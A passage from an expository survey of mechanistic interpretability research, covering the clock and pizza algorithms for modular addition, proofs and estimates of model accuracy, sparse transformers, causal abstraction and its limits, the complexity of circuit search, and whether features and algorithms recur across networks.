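This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, while 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87 and 8 scores cos 180° = −1.

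With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by adding the scores for five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

Several kinds of evidence support this explanation. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are prominent in the vectors that represent the numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The neurons affect the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. Ablating the five frequencies reduces accuracy to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improves performance.

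The network memorised its training pairs early, but it became accurate on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, and then quite suddenly. By tracking the five frequencies from their explanation, Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism had been growing gradually before the jump. The explanation describes these trained networks and not modular addition in general, since other training settings can produce a different algorithm for the same sum (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025).

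A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with this sum lowered the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The sum therefore describes what the network does but leaves out whatever causes its small errors.

### From an explanation to a proof

In a larger network, the part that an explanation leaves out might cause failures on untested inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Such a proof has to assume that every unexplained part does as much harm as possible.

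In one study, researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 63 gets roughly 41 times the weight of 60.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
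|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the parts of the network separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how the head ranks and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Running every input requires no understanding of the network, but quickly becomes impossible for larger networks. The second proof uses the separation between where the head attends and what it copies, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it needs to consider only lists with at most three different numbers. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. There was also some evidence that, for proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations give better guarantees.

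The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. These may nearly cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for the worst combination unless it can rule it out, and that allowance grows quickly with the number of components. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. An explanation can therefore be largely correct even when the guarantee is weak, and the 70.2% figure partly reflects how pessimistic the method is.

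### Models with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks that an explanation of a network let researchers estimate, rather than prove, the network's accuracy from its weights. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, for researchers to try this on.

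ARC has spent most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, this just means finding the smaller one. A version built by hand does it perfectly with two neurons:

after reading x₀: A = ReLU(x₀), B = ReLU(−x₀)

after reading x₁: A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The network chooses the first position if A is larger and the second if B is. For the list (3, 1), A ends at 0 and B at 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

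The trained version has ten parameters and works in nearly the same way. But for some inputs, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of random examples.

ARC's stricter test for full understanding requires that an explanation rely on no more bits of information about the weights than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The ten-parameter explanation uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for the near equality of the coefficients, and plausibly passes.

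The largest network that ARC considers more or less understood has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers. The next one it studied in depth has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC describes all but the tiniest networks in the collection as a considerable challenge.

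Size alone can't explain the difficulty. The modular addition network has 512 neurons, yet a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it does, because the same formula recurs throughout its weights. ARC's standard is also much stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues applied, since a description of what the neurons do must yield a number to count.

### Networks trained to be easier to interpret

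Another approach is to train language models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well.

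One circuit, with just nine connections, determines whether the network closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

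A different circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, the same as one in five, and the average keeps falling as the list grows. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

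But small circuits are not always faithful to the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tried the search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to have learned. About 30 components were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". In another test, many circuits failed completely on a type of sentence that the full model got right 81% of the time. Drori blames the way the search removes components, not sparse training. Some of the problem may arise because Drori replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages.

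Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain single weights without choosing a task. They removed a weight and had a language model write a rule for where in a text the removal mattered. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rules reliably passed for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, and 1.5% in a dense model trained on the same stories. Sparse training therefore made considerably more of the weights explainable, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no simple rule that passed.

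Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of limiting the weights. Their model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can affect any one token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron was active in new excerpts. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. For neurons in a dense model of the same width, it was right 66.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

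Because the active neurons and their output vectors are known, this model can also be used to test methods that try to recover such vectors. A sparse autoencoder, which models only the layer's output, could in principle have found the vectors exactly, but its closest matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 with them. A transcoder, which models how the layer turns its input into its output, reached 0.71.

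Both kinds of sparsity make networks less efficient. OpenAI's models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the best ones. The story model needs eight times as many neurons in each layer as a dense model that predicts equally well. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small can't show how a network represents abstract reasoning or broad knowledge of the world.

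It is also unclear how much these models reveal about ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. But they had trained the sparse model and the maps to make such translations work, so the result is stronger evidence that the two models hold the same information than that they process it in the same way.

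*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took a dense GPT-2 and made its attention sparse through further training. On two tasks, the overlap between the important heads and connections in the sparse model and those in the original was limited, though greater than chance would predict. The training had reorganised the computation, so researchers still have to test whether a circuit found in the sparse model also exists in the dense one.

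## Mathematical limits on finding one correct explanation

The explanation of the modular addition network passed strict tests, but a different explanation might have passed them too. Whether this can happen depends on what counts as a match between an explanation and a network. The theory of causal abstraction defines this precisely, and several mathematical results show to what extent the definition allows more than one explanation of the same network.

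### Matching an algorithm to a network

In causal abstraction, a simple algorithm explains a network if intervening on the network and making the matching intervention on the algorithm always give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention.

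One of their examples is a small network that judges whether two pairs show the same relation. If the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, the answer is "yes" for (1, 1) and (0, 0), where both pairs match, and for (1, 0) and (0, 1), where neither does. It is "no" for (1, 1) and (0, 1). The proposed algorithm compares the numbers within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. The network's first layer computes

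h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

and with p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of zero means "yes", and a positive output means "no". The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero when the first two inputs are equal, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first comparison.

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, tests this. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), p is 0 and q is 1, so the output is 0.01, or "no". Copying h₁ and h₂ from an input that begins with (1, 0) changes p to 1, and the output becomes zero, or "yes". In the algorithm, changing the first comparison from "same" to "different" also changes the answer to "yes", because the second comparison is already "different". The results match. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange-intervention accuracy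 (IIA) as

IIA = interventions with matching results / interventions tried

For this algorithm, IIA is 100%. Another algorithm compares the first input value with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two comparisons agree. It gives the right answer on all 16 possible inputs, so we can't rule it out from behaviour alone. But if we match its first comparison to h₁ and h₂, its IIA over all pairs of inputs is 50%, no better than guessing.

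### More than one explanation can pass

Several explanations may pass less demanding tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network so small that we can list every circuit. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. Everything outside a circuit stays at 0, even when an experimenter forces A or B to 1 in the full network.

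| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, "A only" and "B only", and nothing else distinguishes them. With ten copies of the input instead of two, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would be perfectly faithful, and ten would tie for smallest.

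Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks in this way. According to *The Dead Salmons*, they found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and many incompatible circuits remained after they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. Fixing the algorithm in advance still leaves some ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can have several maps between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

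Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could determine it uniquely. To apply this idea to explanations, *The Dead Salmons* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure errors. Each explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

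where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error. IIA is a special case, equal to 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and D counts each wrong answer as 1.

Adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. In the table, the two interventions rule out every circuit except the one with both A and B. But we knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, a backup may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose it.

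Several explanations can still be useful. "A only" predicts the network's output on every input, which may be all an engineer needs. But it would mislead an engineer who ablated A to remove the behaviour, because B would still produce the behaviour, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting that either pathway is enough, instead of choosing one.

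### What an unrestricted map can match

In the equality example, the map from neurons to the algorithm's variables was simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
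- each layer gives every input a different activation vector;
- at each layer, every possible output can result from some activation vector;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Since no two inputs share an activation vector, the vector identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work like a lookup table. For each interchange intervention, it can produce an activation vector that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm. The match then results from the map and is not evidence of how the network computes. The equality network above does not meet the second condition, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set h₁ and h₂ to zero. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the condition if their activations have unlimited precision.

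Experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to choose between two names, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match throughout training.

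More powerful maps can also erase apparent findings. In a small network trained on a version of the equality task, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. One such map exceeded 80% IIA even on an untrained network.

A good reply to the theorem is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The nonlinear map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were absent from its training data. But maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so an ordinary test on unseen sentences would not have revealed the problem.

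Restricting the map to linear functions also blocks the proof. In the largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training but was sometimes higher, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that later parts of a system can easily read information stored linearly. They also point out that a rotation was enough to reveal the equality algorithm in a trained network. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information nonlinearly. If a language model does too, a linear search could miss the variable.

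These explanations therefore depend heavily on the assumption of linearity, which IIA alone can't test. Researchers faced a similar choice when deciding how powerful a probe should be.

### False matches through linear maps

Linear maps can also give misleading explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output.

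Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but no later part of the network reads it. A positive second entry leads to "is" and a negative one to "are". In "The man next to the counter", the activation is (−1, 1), so the network continues with "is". Now describe the activation with two new variables:

u = first entry

w = first entry + second entry

This is a reversible linear map. For the "man" sentence, u is −1 and w is 0. Copying u = 1 from a "woman" sentence while holding w at 0 turns the activation into (1, −1), and the network continues with "are". The experiment suggests that the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although it never reads the entry for gender.

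Sutter and colleagues found this false rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use. They also proved that rotations alone can produce false matches, though under stricter conditions.

The same method seemed to find the carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit addition, where rotations had failed. But removing the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12%. The small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores the dimensions the method found, because other parts of the model could have compensated. A more revealing test showed that the method could also use the direction that signals a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

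Another check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two were at right angles in both false matches, but could line up in real subject-verb agreement. Right angles are a warning sign of a false match, though a false match can occur without them because unrelated directions may also overlap.

### The cost of searching for a circuit

Even when a best circuit exists, finding it may take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all at a billion per second would take around 7 × 10²⁶ years. The published circuit for choosing between names has 26 heads. Even if that number were known in advance, about 3 × 10²⁸ candidates would remain.

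A problem with many candidate solutions can sometimes be solved efficiently. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route on a road map without trying every route. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether circuit discovery allows similar shortcuts in MLPs, treating each neuron as a unit.

One problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input puts the problem in a class thought to be harder still. Finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also intractable under the standards of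 approximation studied, and so are several searches for neurons to ablate or patch.

The NP-hardness results do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily make circuits much easier to find. Researchers can translate the search for a circuit on a single input into 3-SAT, but the translated problem may be so much larger that the faster algorithm saves little or no time.

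Adolfi and colleagues also found that many of the problems stay hard even when quantities such as the number of layers are small. This result rests on the assumption that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Finding a circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential is easier than finding the smallest circuit, and still useful. Researchers can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one test per neuron, but other neurons in the resulting circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing search methods sometimes give interesting results because they are well suited to finding such circuits.

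These are worst-case results. They show that any efficient method would fail on some networks if P ≠ NP, but not that trained networks are among them. Trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Still, a researcher who wants to predict or change a behaviour may have little need for the smallest possible circuit.

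### Null hypotheses and error bars

The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

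The equivalent check for a neural network is to run the whole analysis on copies with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

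*The Dead Salmons* applied this test to probes. Probes for positive and negative film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, because the test measures what training added, and much of the information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

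The parts of a model that are randomized for comparison determine what a test can show. One test on the latitude and longitude of places compared a small Pythia model with copies that had random layers but kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did significantly better. Training had therefore improved the later layers' representation of location, but a comparison with guessing would also have credited them with information already in the word vectors.

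Researchers also often report IIA as a single number, although they estimate it from a limited sample of interventions. If 90 of 100 independent interventions match, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 95%. Including the variation between repeated searches for the map would widen it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes evaluations of causal claims that remain statistically valid no matter when the experimenter stops testing.

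More data can't settle every choice between explanations. In the network with two pathways, "A only" and "B only" both reproduce the output perfectly on every input, so collecting more ordinary runs would make both scores more certain without favouring either circuit.

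## Whether findings carry over from one network to another

Even a fully tested explanation of one network would be of limited use if the next network worked differently. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compare this to a world where the cells of each species had completely different parts. Biologists there might study only a few important species instead of cells in general. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to focus on a few important models and hope they stopped changing every year.

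*Zoom In* makes three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the basic units of a network, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

The last claim is known as universality. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for universality, which they described as anecdotal, was that image classifiers with four different architectures had neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features.

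Networks can be alike in the information they hold, in the features that represent it, or in the algorithm they use. If a probe can decode a landmark's country from either of two networks, both hold that information. If each has a neuron for Italy, they also share a feature. If each finds the capital by first identifying the country, they share an algorithm. Evidence for one kind of similarity may be weak evidence for the others, because networks can use the same features in different algorithms, or different features in the same algorithm.

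### Matching neurons between networks

The most direct test of shared features is to run the same inputs through two networks and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model that correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. They therefore repeated the search among random mixtures of each layer's neurons and computed

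excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and the best mixtures average 0.25, the excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they note there is no principled threshold. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.3%, qualified. The share was also 1.3% in a small Pythia model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

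The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many responded to one word, and others to a comma just before the current token, a position in the text, or a topic such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the loss.

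Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviours. But their test requires a close match between individual neurons, so it can miss features that networks divide among neurons differently. If one model has a single neuron for Canada and another has ten, one for each province, and the provinces come up equally often, each of the ten would correlate with the first at only about 0.3.

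*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched neurons in an image generator with neurons in other vision models. It counted two neurons as a match if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours, rather than if their similarity passed a threshold. The matches included neurons for edges and for faces, so some features recur even in networks trained for very different tasks.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended this work to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They counted a pair only if each neuron was the other's single nearest neighbour. The number of shared neurons followed

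shared neurons = c × N^α

where N is the number of neurons in a model and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, which rules out the larger pool of candidates as the whole explanation.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, and more of them specialised in code or mathematics. Dravid and colleagues used a shared neuron that responds to JavaScript to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. This was a single case study, but it suggests that looking for shared neurons is an easy way to find useful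 ones.

To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features than neurons and a limited budget for keeping them apart. It then maximises

Σ r^(−β) × ln(1 + s(r)), subject to Σ s(r) ≤ κN

Here r is a feature's rank in importance, s(r) is how cleanly a single neuron isolates it, N is the number of neurons, and β and κ are constants. Because of the logarithm, making an already clean feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best solution isolates the most important features, and the number isolated to a given level of cleanness grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of isolated features. The remaining neurons respond to mixtures of features, and these mixtures differ between networks, so the neurons have no match in other networks.

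The observed values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues assumed this pattern of importance instead of measuring it. The model also assumes superposition. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, many unmatched neurons may divide the same subjects in different ways.

### Comparing whole representations

Networks can represent inputs in much the same way even if none of their neurons match. Rotating a layer's activation vectors changes every entry, but leaves the distances between inputs the same. Researchers therefore also compare which inputs each network places close together. A common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

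overlap = average over inputs of (number of neighbours shared by both networks / k)

where k is the number of nearest neighbours considered for each input. If the three nearest neighbours of "Colosseum" are "Pantheon", "Forum" and "Vatican" in one network and "Pantheon", "Forum" and "stadium" in the other, the overlap for that input is 2/3. The measure also works for networks that process different kinds of data, such as pictures and their captions.

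Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola used this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained with different goals and types of data. They reasoned, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), that images, texts and sounds are all partial observations of the same world.

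Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. For example, if researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best score, two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. To correct for such effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so they no longer corresponded between the networks, then measured how much similarity remained by chance.

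After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared on measures that compare the overall structure of the representations. Each input's neighbours still overlapped substantially from one network to another, even between different types of data, but the distances between neighbours did not match. For example, if one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 4 and 10, each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, although the distances differ. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

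*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models under increasingly strict criteria for convergence. When the criterion required closer agreement on how similar two inputs are, the models agreed much less, and larger models lost most of their advantage over smaller ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that studies using different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. A claim that representations converge is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the criterion.

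Agreement on neighbours also doesn't show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't determine this, because several properties of the world may vary together. *Zoom In* had given the example of a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, which would correlate strongly even though they are importantly different features.

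### Clocks and pizzas

To find out whether networks share an algorithm, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out what each network does. Modular addition is the main test case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention weights fixed at a constant value. They studied one network of each kind closely, and both arranged the numbers in circles. The network with ordinary attention seemed to add angles, the "clock" method described earlier for addition modulo 113. The other seemed to use a different method, which they named the "pizza".

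The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies on the line that joins 1 and 7. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2, such as 3 and 11, lies on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 4 and 10 add up to 2, while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

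The clock scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), as before, and the pizza multiplies this by another factor:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × clock score

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 9 and 5, the right answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.5 with the pizza. For 4 and 10, it scores 1 and 0. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy with one circle was only 32.8%, because nearly opposite numbers also get low scores. The full network avoids these errors by combining several circles.

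The architecture helps determine which method a network learns. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). As Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and learned attention, the networks switched quite sharply from one method to the other. Only 34% of their one-layer networks used circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

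*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. The researchers grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to one such group formed a flat disc, as in the pizza network, whereas a true clock would have produced a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention, also had nearly the same geometry.

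They explain this with a formula for the input to each neuron:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The group forms a disc if φ and ψ are equal for every neuron in it, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if they are independent. Networks without attention that received the two numbers' vectors side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count these networks as part of the same family, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

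*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes all these networks even more abstractly. In its account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

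So whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. The abstract description alone would not predict how their errors differ. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each of their networks to one circle, the pizza network failed completely for certain differences between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

### The same method with different features

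Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn any such rule by representing each element a as a matrix ρ(a):

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
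2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the clock's score.

Most groups allow several sets of matrices. For rearrangements of five objects, one set records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, while another uses 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of their algorithm in networks trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks from different random starts on the rearrangements of five objects, the networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many. They call this weak universality,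 meaning that the networks share general principles but the particular features and circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers disagree about even the shared algorithm, and they can't establish that two networks use the same one while they disagree about what either network does. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets. Cosets are sets of related elements, such as all the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Yet the matrix explanation had passed demanding tests. In one network, ablating the part of the neurons' activity that represented ρ(ab) for the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

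Chughtai and colleagues still think a periodic table of features may be possible for real tasks. It would list the features that networks can learn, as mathematicians can list the sets of matrices for a group. Researchers could use it to decide what to look for in a new network, but they would still have to check which features the network had learned.

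## The dispute over a general science of interpretability

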